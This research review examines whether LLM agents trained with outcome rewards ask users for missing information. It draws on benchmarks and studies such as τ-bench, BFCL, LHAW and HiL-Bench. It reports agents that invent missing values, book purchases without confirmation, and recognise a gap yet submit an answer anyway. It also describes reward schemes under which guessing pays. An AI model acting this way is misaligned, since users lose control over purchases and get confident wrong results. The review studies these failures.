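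This matters because a lot of agent training apparently includes nobody who could answer the agent's questions. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were both trained with reinforcement learning on software tasks scored by unit tests. GLM-4.5 was also trained on web searches, where the reward was the accuracy of the final answer.

The search tasks may discourage clarifying questions even more. The GLM team obscured some of the details it took from web pages, so that the agent would have to search to work out what a question referred to. Asking the user what they meant would defeat the purpose of such a task.

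It seems plausible, then, that coding and search training teaches agents to resolve incomplete requests without asking. This is an inference, because neither team reports how often its model asked before and after this training. In the train example, the agent would learn not to ask if, among requests it can't tell apart, tasks without a user outnumbered tasks with one by more than three to one.

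An agent may often recognise from the setting whether a user is available, as with GLM-4.5's mixture of tasks. It can also find many missing details by reading the code, in which case not asking is the right habit. But *GLM-4.5* reports that training on search and software tasks also improved general tool use. If skills carry over between kinds of task, habits about asking might too.

### Correct actions without permission

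Now suppose the agent knows the date and has found a £48 seat. As in τ-bench, an agent that books it without permission gets the same reward as one that first asks "Shall I book it?" and hears yes, because both buy the same ticket.

A confirmation request can still raise the reward by catching mistakes. Suppose 10% of bookings go wrong. If the user notices half of these mistakes when asked to confirm, and the agent corrects them, asking raises the success rate from 90% to 95%. If the agent asks in half the attempts, the credit for asking is +0.025. A penalty of 0.05 per question would cancel the gain in success rate.

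The gain also shrinks as the agent improves. At 99% accuracy, catching half the errors earns a credit of only +0.0025. An outcome reward therefore gives the most capable agents the least incentive to ask for permission, although users presumably still want to approve their own purchases.

Scoring every failure as 0 causes a related problem. A non-refundable ticket for the wrong day gets the same score as no ticket, so an agent that doesn't know the date has nothing to lose by guessing. If a wrong ticket scored −1 instead, and every failed booking produced one, guessing would average 0.225 − 0.775 = −0.55, while a question that nobody answered would still score 0. Asking would then beat guessing whatever share of requests had someone to answer, so there would be no break-even share. An agent could learn to stop and ask even in training tasks without a user, though it might also learn to stop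 too often in tasks where it has only a moderate chance of success.

### One score for every turn

The calculation so far treats asking as the only choice in the episode, but an agent makes many others. It searches the timetable, picks a fare, enters the passenger's details and so on. One score has to cover all of them. For a single episode, training changes the model in the direction

A · (∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T))

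where a₁ to a_T are the agent's messages and tool calls, and each ∇log π is again the change that makes one of them more likely. The same credit A multiplies every term. If the agent asks for the date, gets it, and then books the wrong train, training makes the good question less likely along with the mistake.

In the original example this happens to one question in ten, and the average still clearly favours asking. But if the agent succeeds at booking only 20% of the time even with the right date, asking earns 0.2 and guessing earns 0.05, so the credit for asking falls from 0.3375 to 0.075. The question is as good as before, but the agent now usually fails at the booking that follows.

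In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that an outcome reward can trap an agent in a cycle. When the agent uses answers poorly, training gives it little reason to ask informative questions, and without informative questions it gets little practice at using answers.

One study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two tasks that required gathering information. In one of them, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a multiple-choice medical question. The reward rose during training, but the questions didn't become more informative, and sometimes became less so.

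To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions and the answers the same, but had a stronger model or a hand-written rule draw the conclusions. This made the link between informative questions and reward much stronger. The agent had been using the answers poorly, so its reward had not reflected the value of its good questions.

They also replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown". Before reinforcement learning, this lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50. Afterwards, the agent scored much higher overall, and losing the replies lowered its score only about half as much, from 61.00 to 55.50. The trained agent was also more likely to stick with its first judgement.

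Some of this may be a real improvement, since an agent that reads the patient's initial description more carefully has less need to ask. But if the questions had also improved, removing the answers should have hurt performance more. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might use the answers better and so avoid this problem.

Zou and colleagues' remedy keeps the outcome reward but redistributes credit within the episode, so that a question gets more credit if the user's reply contained new information. This raised final performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks. An outcome reward can therefore measure success well but still give too little guidance on which turns produced it.

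### Training on problems that always have an answer

If every training task has an answer and the agent never needs more information to find it, then stopping to say that information is missing always scores zero. Reinforcement learning on such tasks should make a model less willing to stop. The clearest test of this is in maths.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. During ordinary training this reply never earned a reward, because every problem had a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and to 8% afterwards. The other models also became less likely to give it.

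Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. After training on this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on ordinary primary-school problems was 85%, compared with 90% after training without the unanswerable ones.

The new habit also carried over to unanswerable factual questions, where the model said "I don't know" 99% of the time with the mixture and 9% without it. This makes it more plausible that habits from coding and search tasks could affect how an agent treats customers, though moving from maths problems to factual questions is a smaller step than moving from those tasks to customer service.

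The 10% mixture had almost no effect on the smallest model, which learned to reply "I don't know" only when unanswerable problems made up 30% or more of its training. It had rarely given that reply to begin with, so training may have had too little to reinforce. The experiment used a different algorithm, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group's mean, but the incentive is the same. However, a model could learn to say "I don't know" without learning to ask for the information it needs.

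*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure called abstention, which includes asking for clarification, expressing doubt and declining to answer. In one example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight, which the prescription depends on. The paper follows the open model Tülu 3 through its training and finds that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made the model abstain less often in cases where it should.

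Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, however. For questions with a missing detail, like the dog's weight, the sharpest drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

They also found that two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Both had learned to reason by imitating text from other models, so this is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Their working often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

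Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families, using questions from AbstentionBench and maths problems with one necessary number removed. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones. In four of the six pairs, the ordinary version was better at abstaining than at answering.

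The reasoning models' prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept reasoning and often gave an answer. If agents behave the same way, noticing that a request is incomplete won't be enough to make them ask.

### Task success with a user available

All of those tests involve a single reply. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents that could search, use tools and question a simulated user. They rewrote precise software and research requests to be vague, but gave the simulated user the original versions. This should favour asking, because the requests lack details that the simulated user can supply.

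Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, was trained with a reward for task success alone. Its score rose from 38.6 to 56.8 on the software task, which was to find the functions that needed changing, and from 18.2 to 25.5 on the research task.

The measure of how well the agent used questions barely moved, falling from 43.7 to 42.5 on the software task and rising from 37.6 to 39.6 on the research task. An episode passes if every question is easy for the user to answer from the original request, and fails if any question is hard or unanswerable. It also fails if the agent asks nothing and gets a vague task wrong. The trained agent got fewer tasks wrong, which should have raised its score somewhat, other things being equal. The drop on the software task therefore suggests that the agent's questions may have become slightly worse.

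The agent also became worse at following users' preferences about how it should interact with them, such as asking questions only at the beginning. Its score for this fell from 69.1 to 57.4 on the software task and from 64.8 to 48.2 on the research task.

From the train example, we would have expected better questions, but that agent could get the date only from the user. A software agent can look through the code for clues, so it may do fairly well without asking.

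Sun and colleagues also trained a version with additional rewards for good questions and for following users' preferences. It did about as well on the software task, scoring 56.3, but it scored 75.6 for using questions well, compared with 42.5 for the version without those rewards. The two agents would have earned almost the same reward for task success, even though they treated their users very differently.

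## Do the trained agents ask when information is missing?

Trained agents sometimes ask for missing information, but not reliably. When researchers deliberately leave something out of a task, agents ask in anywhere from none to nearly all of the runs, depending on the model, the kind of task and a sentence or two in the prompt. Only a few teams have tested the same model before and after training with simulated users. In those tests, the trained agents did better overall, but there is little sign that they learned to ask.

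### Tests where acting is the wrong move

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of how well models call tools. Its multi-turn part has about 800 tasks in four sets of roughly equal size. The base tasks give the agent everything it needs, and the other three sets alter them. One adds a lot of irrelevant context, one withholds a tool, and the missing-parameter set leaves a required value out of one of the user's messages. In the missing-parameter set, the agent should notice that the value is missing and wait to make the call that needs it. The test's developers wrote the user's messages in advance, and a later message supplies the value.

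In *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a program scores the agent by checking whether its calls execute correctly and produce the expected results. The program doesn't grade the agent's questions, so "Which order is it?" earns the same credit as "I can't do that yet" if the agent gets the missing value either way. An agent that makes up a value will normally fail, but so will one that asks a perfect question and then makes a mistake elsewhere. The score therefore mixes waiting when information is missing with general skill at using tools, which makes the before-and-after results hard to interpret.

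*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses a language model to grade the same tasks. The grading prompt lists four reactions to a missing value: asking for it, inferring it correctly from context, explaining what is missing, and calling the tool anyway. The last counts as an error. This grading is closer to what we want to know, since an agent has no reason to ask for a value it can find earlier in the conversation.

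ACEBench, the test that inspired Kimi K2's pipeline, includes a set of imperfect requests. In some, a required value is missing or has the wrong format, and in others none of the tools can do what the user wants. An agent passes if it points out the problem, whether or not it asks a question.

Earlier tests of this kind mostly found that agents ask too little. Liu and colleagues summarise two. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents tended to invent missing values instead of asking for them. In ClarifyMT-Bench, all ten models asked too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

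### Two AgenticQwen models before and after training

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with simulated users to produce their AgenticQwen models, and tested both on BFCL. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Base | Missing tool | Missing parameter | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 45.5 |
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 55.5 |
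| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 35.0 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| AgenticQwen-8B | 56.0 | 47.5 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

The larger model improved a lot on everything except the missing-parameter tasks. If training had taught it to ask for missing values, we would expect a large gain there. The result is odder because the model gained 38 points on the missing-tool tasks, where the agent also has to hold back until it gets what it needs. The reason may be that a missing tool is harder to overlook, since an agent can guess a missing date but can't make up a working tool.

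The smaller model gained 13 points on missing parameters, but this could reflect better tool use rather than learning to ask. It also gained 20.5 points on the base tasks, and an agent that uses tools better will pass more tasks of every kind. We can try to separate the two effects by dividing the missing-parameter score by the base score. For the 8B model this ratio barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.60, about what we'd expect if the model had become better with tools without changing when it asks. For the 30B model it fell from 0.60 to 0.48, so the larger model may even have become a bit worse at holding back when information is missing, with its better tool use making up the difference. This comparison is crude because it assumes that the tasks where an agent holds back are no easier or harder than the rest.

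The number of tasks also limits what we can conclude. With about 200 tasks in each set, the 95% margin on the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

or about 9 percentage points here. The 30B model's change on missing parameters is therefore 1 ± 9, so anything from a moderate loss to a moderate gain would fit. The 8B model's gain, 13 ± 9, is probably real. But the difference between the two gains is 12 ± 12, so it isn't even clear that the two models responded differently. Comparing the models task by task would narrow these margins, because they all attempted the same tasks, but Lyu and colleagues report only the totals.

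Qwen3-235B, the model that produced the practice tasks, may also have limited how well the agents could learn to handle missing information. It scored only 35.0 on missing parameters itself, compared with 58.5 on the base tasks.

### Using τ-bench as the reward

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They used τ-bench's score almost unchanged as the outcome reward, but dropped the check that the agent had told the customer the required figures, because in their experience it got in the way of learning to call the tools. An agent helping Mei Davis, for example, would no longer need to tell her how much each option saves. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 simulated-user episodes that human experts and another model had checked.

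On BFCL's missing-parameter tasks, the 32B model's score rose from 20.0 to 28.5 after fine-tuning on good episodes, then to 30.0 after reinforcement learning. The 14B model's score rose from 16.0 to 21.5 and then to 25.0, while the 8B model's rose from 13.0 to 16.5 and then fell to 15.0. Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the 32B model's gain. The changes from reinforcement learning are within the margin of error for all three models.

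Zhao and colleagues also ran a more telling experiment, in which they skipped the fine-tuning and applied only reinforcement learning to the 32B model.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2 | 61.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5 | 41.0 |
| BFCL base | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| BFCL missing parameter | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The agent became much better at serving simulated customers of shops and airlines, the two settings it had practised in. Those tasks require asking customers who they are and what they want, so it presumably became no worse at asking there. It did not get better at handling missing values in other settings. However, the base score didn't change either, so the problem may be a general failure to transfer rather than anything specific to asking.

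The training logs are ambiguous too. Average episode length rose early on and settled at 21–23 turns, but this count includes both messages to the user and tool calls, so the extra turns may not have contained any questions. The agents also transferred customers to a human less often as training went on. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as less reliance on tools that contribute little. It could also mean that the agents learned to continue with cases they would previously have transferred.

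These scores are only comparable within one paper. Lyu and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen3-32B scores 30.5 on missing parameters and 50.5 on the base tasks, while Zhao and colleagues report 20.0 and 29.5. The two teams used different versions of BFCL and probably different settings, and the resulting gap in scores is larger than most of the training effects.

### Removing details from long tasks

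BFCL's tasks are short, and agents aren't penalized for asking. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer jobs. It started with complete tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. The chosen tasks were ones that agents did reasonably well on when given all the information.

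A language model then split each request into pieces, such as a threshold or the location of a file. It rated how much removing each piece would hurt and how easily an agent could guess it. Pieces with a high value of

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

were the best candidates for removal, and the team deleted one or two per task. Agents then attempted the shortened tasks several times. If every attempt failed, the team classed the missing detail as critical. If only some attempts succeeded or the results varied, the task was divergent, and if agents reliably succeeded anyway, it was benign. This check is valuable because a detail that seems essential on paper may turn out to be sitting in a folder that the agent can open. The final set has 121 critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks.

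Agents can ask questions through a tool called ask_user. A language model with access to the original request answers questions about the deleted pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement about everything else. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model called ask_user at least once.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
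| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

Pu and colleagues report no results for Kimi, GLM or Qwen models. Among the models they tested, all but GPT-5.2 asked far less on programming tasks than on tool-use tasks. Some of this gap is reasonable, since about a third of the programming tasks were benign and an agent can learn a lot by reading the code. But another third were missing a critical detail, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked about any of them.

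Agents solved more tasks when they asked for missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all of the original MCP-Atlas tasks within three attempts. When details were missing, it solved 47% without ask_user and 78% with it. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 went from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom asked, stayed at 79%.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) also removed details from TheAgentCompany tasks and gave the agents an ask_user tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, all far below the figures from Pu and colleagues. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

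### Gaps that appear halfway through

In LHAW, a careful reader could spot many of the gaps in the request itself. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, where they show up only once the agent starts working. Half of the 300 tasks are programming problems, and half are questions that require querying a database in SQL. Human annotators put three to five gaps in each task.

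Some gaps are missing values, such as a database question that requires the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining how fast "quick" is. Others are ambiguities, such as a request to include "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The rest are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names schools in the south. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database questions when it could explore the databases, and about 11% when it saw only the task descriptions.

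The agent can call a tool named ask_human. A language model compares the question with a list of the missing details and returns the stored answer if the question matches one. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Elfeki and colleagues checked that agents almost never succeed without these answers and that at least one model usually succeeds when it has them all. Agents can therefore rarely succeed by guessing, unlike in τ-bench.

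They score the questions with two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved within three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask, along with its recall.

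| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL recall | Code, full information | Code, must ask | Code recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

Part of this collapse follows from the design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that asked about each gap with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, would resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 13% of the time. Recall is a fairer measure of how well the models ask, but it is still low. On the programming tasks, every model asked about less than 40% of the gaps.

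Scale Labs points out on the benchmark's leaderboard page that asking well isn't always enough to finish the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Ask-F1 on the programming tasks, 41.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of them with an Ask-F1 of 29.9%.

Qwen3-32B, the only Qwen model that Elfeki and colleagues tested, did much worse. Before they trained it further, its Ask-F1 was 18% on database tasks and 4% on programming tasks, measured on only 30 tasks of each kind.

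Newer models still rarely ask in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

### Not noticing, or noticing and carrying on

An agent that never notices the second water bottle and an agent that notices it but picks one anyway will both return a bottle without asking. They need different training because the first has to learn to recognise when information is missing, while the second has to learn to stop and ask.

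To look for this difference, Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify what went wrong in more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly didn't notice that information was missing. In 76–88% of their reasoning failures on database tasks, they adopted a wrong belief and reasoned from it. Giving them the ask_human tool changed little, because they seldom saw a reason to use it.

Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognized that it was stuck. In 45% of the database failures that involved straying from the task's requirements, it said so in its reasoning but submitted an answer anyway. This figure comes from runs without ask_human, so it had nobody to ask and submitting something may have been sensible. But the share fell by only about five percentage points when the tool was available.

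*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, which fits what Tsvilodub and colleagues found with maths problems.

The wording of a request also affects whether agents notice that information is missing. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase like "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Agents could more easily tell that something was missing when the detail was deleted completely. This is a particular problem when the agent needs to ask a disambiguating question, because "Return the water bottle" reads like a complete request even if it's unclear which bottle the user means. A return request that names no item is obviously incomplete.

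How often an agent asks also depends on what the prompt says about the user. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks with different notes about the user. It asked 186 questions over 300 runs with no note, 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and 266 when told that the user was sitting there waiting to answer. The model also asked more often when the missing detail was more important. It asked about once per run when the detail was critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five runs when the detail was benign and the user was busy. So this model at least could tell to some extent which gaps mattered, and its default rate of asking depended partly on what it assumed about the user.

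### Asking when nothing is missing

Not all of the extra questions were useful. Going from no note to a waiting user added 80 questions, all of which a real user would have had to read and answer. The average gain from asking rose by only 2.3 points, from 23.3 to 25.6.

GPT-5.2 asked for clarification the most in LHAW and was also the most prone to asking unnecessarily. A language-model judge found unnecessary clarification in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs that contained questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. LHAW's task scores don't penalize questions, so a model that asks too much can still outscore other models.

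In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Agents were better at following explicit instructions about confirmation. On tasks that required an action, they asked questions in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to confirm it, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to go ahead.

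The best figures on needless questions for GLM and Qwen models come from Matsnev (2026, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*). In one test, agents shop in a simulated online store, and half of the requests lack details such as the colour. Matsnev compared two prompts that both told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The first also had the agent rate its confidence in each action, and the second had it rate how complete the request was before choosing an action. The rates below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy Matsnev reports.

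| Model and prompt | Asked when the request was incomplete | Asked when it was complete |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, rates its confidence | 30% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7, also rates the request | 83% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, rates its confidence | 6% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, also rates the request | 51% | 51% |

The second prompt made GLM-4.7 ask much more often when it should, but it also doubled the needless questions. With the first prompt, Qwen3.5-35B asked far more often when nothing was missing than when something was. A request for a black leather case is harder to match than a request for any case, so the model may have asked for help when it couldn't find the product. With the second prompt, it asked about half the time whether or not information was missing.

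These results show why a test of asking needs complete requests as well as incomplete ones, though the samples are small, at about 100 tasks each. Recall doesn't count unnecessary questions, so on recall alone, Qwen3.5-35B's rise from 6% to 51% would have looked like a big improvement.

GLM-4.7 also behaved very differently in a second test, where Matsnev removed an object or a location from descriptions of household chores. With the first prompt, it asked about fewer than 5% of the incomplete chores, despite the instruction to seek clarification.

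### What we can't tell about Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5

None of these tests shows how often Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5 asks for missing information. The closest results are for their successors. *π-Bench* (2026) gives agents 100 long tasks for simulated professionals who leave some requirements unstated. An agent gets credit for proactivity if it meets a hidden requirement unprompted or asks a focused question about it. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually states the requirement.

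Kimi K2.5 had the lowest proactivity score of nine models, at 43.1%. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 67.0%, while GLM-5.1 scored 58.4% and Qwen3.6 Plus scored 64.0%. Kimi K2.5's task completion score was much closer to the others, at 61.6% compared with 65.6% for GPT-5.4. So it did fairly good work once users had told it everything, but it often waited for them to do so. An agent could also score well on proactivity by guessing correctly instead of asking, so the score doesn't measure how often agents ask.

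The filter in K2's data pipeline didn't obviously require questions, which could have made Kimi K2.5 ask less. But K2.5 also went through new fine-tuning and much more reinforcement learning, and either could have had the same effect. It might have asked even less without the simulated users.

Testing whether a training stage teaches a model to ask for missing information requires versions of the model saved just before and just after that stage. For K2, this means comparing the same fine-tuning with and without the synthetic tool-use episodes, and the model before and after training on feedback from its own critic. For GLM-4.5, it means comparing the agent expert before and after training on whole episodes, and the main model before and after the reward for single tool calls. Neither company has published such a comparison. Comparing a finished model with its base version, from before any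 fine-tuning, would measure the combined effect of all these stages.

The 32B model that Zhao and colleagues trained scored 10 points higher on missing parameters than the model they started from, but 8.5 of those points were already there in the version saved before reinforcement learning with simulated customers. Someone who saw only the starting and final scores might well have credited that reinforcement learning with the whole gain.

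The test would also have to be larger than BFCL's. Reliably detecting a rise in the asking rate from 30% to 35% would take roughly 1,400 incomplete requests for each version of the model, or somewhat fewer if both versions got the same requests.

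## How much do simulated users differ from real ones?

Simulated users tend to be more helpful than real ones. They write in full sentences, often give more details at once, and object less when the agent gets something wrong. In τ-bench, the same agent usually succeeds less often when people play the customer instead of a simulator. In one careful test, training agents with less helpful simulated users didn't reliably fix the problem.

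### What the simulated user holds back

An agent only gets practice at asking for clarification if the user knows something the agent needs and doesn't volunteer it. Simulator designs differ a lot in what the user knows and volunteers.

The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from Upstage, describes a simulated user that refines its requirements during the conversation. The simulator writes a large task, splits it into smaller ones and presents them over several turns. For example, the simulated user might ask for flights to Busan, look at the results, and then ask for the cheapest one before noon. Upstage made 177,375 training samples this way, averaging 3.16 turns each. The agent learns from them to keep track of a growing request. But the simulated user brings up each new requirement itself, and the report doesn't mention withholding details until the agent asks,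 so an agent might get through many of these conversations without asking a clarifying question.

*K2-Horizon*, from a university institute and unrelated to Kimi K2, withholds information in only some tasks. Its standard requests must contain every value the agent needs. For multi-turn conversations, the team also made versions that leave out one to three key values, so the agent has to ask for them. The simulated user sees only the agent's replies, so the agent also has to tell the user what it found. The team used these episodes in mid-training, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model learned from them by imitation.

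*BehaviorPilot* (2026) prompts the simulated user to leave at least one concrete detail, such as a date or a quantity, out of the first message. The user supplies it when the agent asks. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of tool use, the simulated user answers direct questions about a few hidden details, such as the new time for a family dinner, and declines all others, so the agent can't rely on the user for information it should look up.

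How useful a question is also depends on what the user can see. In *CARE* (2026), the user sees only what a real customer would and, for example, learns that an order has been delivered only from the agent or a card on the screen. The user in *Cowork-Gym* (2026) can look at the permitted parts of a shared workspace, correct misunderstandings and edit the agent's draft. That user may well correct a wrong guess, so the agent has less reason to ask before it starts.

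### Replacing the simulator with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then ran the same agent with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

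The next table compares people with GPT-4o, which played the customer when Zhao and colleagues trained agents on τ-bench's tasks.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and zip code, plus the order number if the customer has it. The real user typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to identify himself again after an error, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the name and zip code in a full sentence and immediately said it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the real user in eight.

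In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the human user wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to the wrong one. An agent trained with simulated users like this gets less practice at recovering from its own misunderstandings.

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of how closely simulated users resemble real ones into a score out of 100. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Qwen3-235B, which plays the user in AgenticQwen's training, scored 71.1. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

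### How much of the gap is the agent's fault?

Some of the drop in success with people comes from users' mistakes as well as the agent's poor questions. The participants were acting out written instructions, and a participant who misread one could lead the agent to the wrong final database. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. It attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users.

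The score is also a poor guide to what people wanted. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful. They rated the number of clarifying questions nearly the same whether the conversation scored 0 or 1. An agent trained on this score would therefore learn little about how many questions people are happy to answer.

Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller average gap. They tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, so that the agent would average 50% with a simulated customer. With American participants, it averaged 45.2%. Its average was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

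The gap between simulated and real users is larger on some tasks than on average. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this gap is probably due to luck in the original five runs, since tasks chosen for extreme results tend to give less extreme results when repeated. Scores also depend on which model simulates the user. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

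The agent asked a question in 56.3% of its messages to people and 51.8% of its messages to simulated customers. The difference was larger in the customers' own messages. People asked the agent something in 9.8% of their messages, and simulated customers did so in 18.8%.

### Making the simulator more realistic

Balog and Zhai call part of this problem the "superuser" effect. Language models know more than most people and give near-perfect answers, which developers want from an assistant but not from a simulated customer.

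Telling a model to act more like a person can make it resemble real users less overall. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. The share of its words that came in its first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

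Another option is to train a model specifically to play the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) did this with human conversations and people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. The simulator was also trained on 13 realistic habits, such as gradually changing the requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this held for all nine other simulators used in testing. The result is encouraging, but all nine are also language models, so it doesn't show that the agents would do better with people.

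Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 82.4–84.4% of τ-bench conversations when frontier models play the customer, compared with 63.6% when people do. This probably overstates the gap. The human figure is identical to the one from Zhou and colleagues, who used the older GPT-5.2 as the agent, so some of the difference may come from the stronger agent.

### Hiding parts of the user's replies

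A simulator like this changes many habits at once, so it's hard to tell which ones help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only how much of the user's reply reached the agent. They split each reply into sentences and hid each sentence with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, leaving the marker "inaudible" in its place. They never hid any of the user's opening message. The simulated user wasn't told that anything was missing, and its goals and information stayed the same.

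Suppose a customer returning a water bottle writes three sentences, and the second gives the order number. The agent might see the first and third with "inaudible" between them. It can then ask for the number or look it up through the customer's account.

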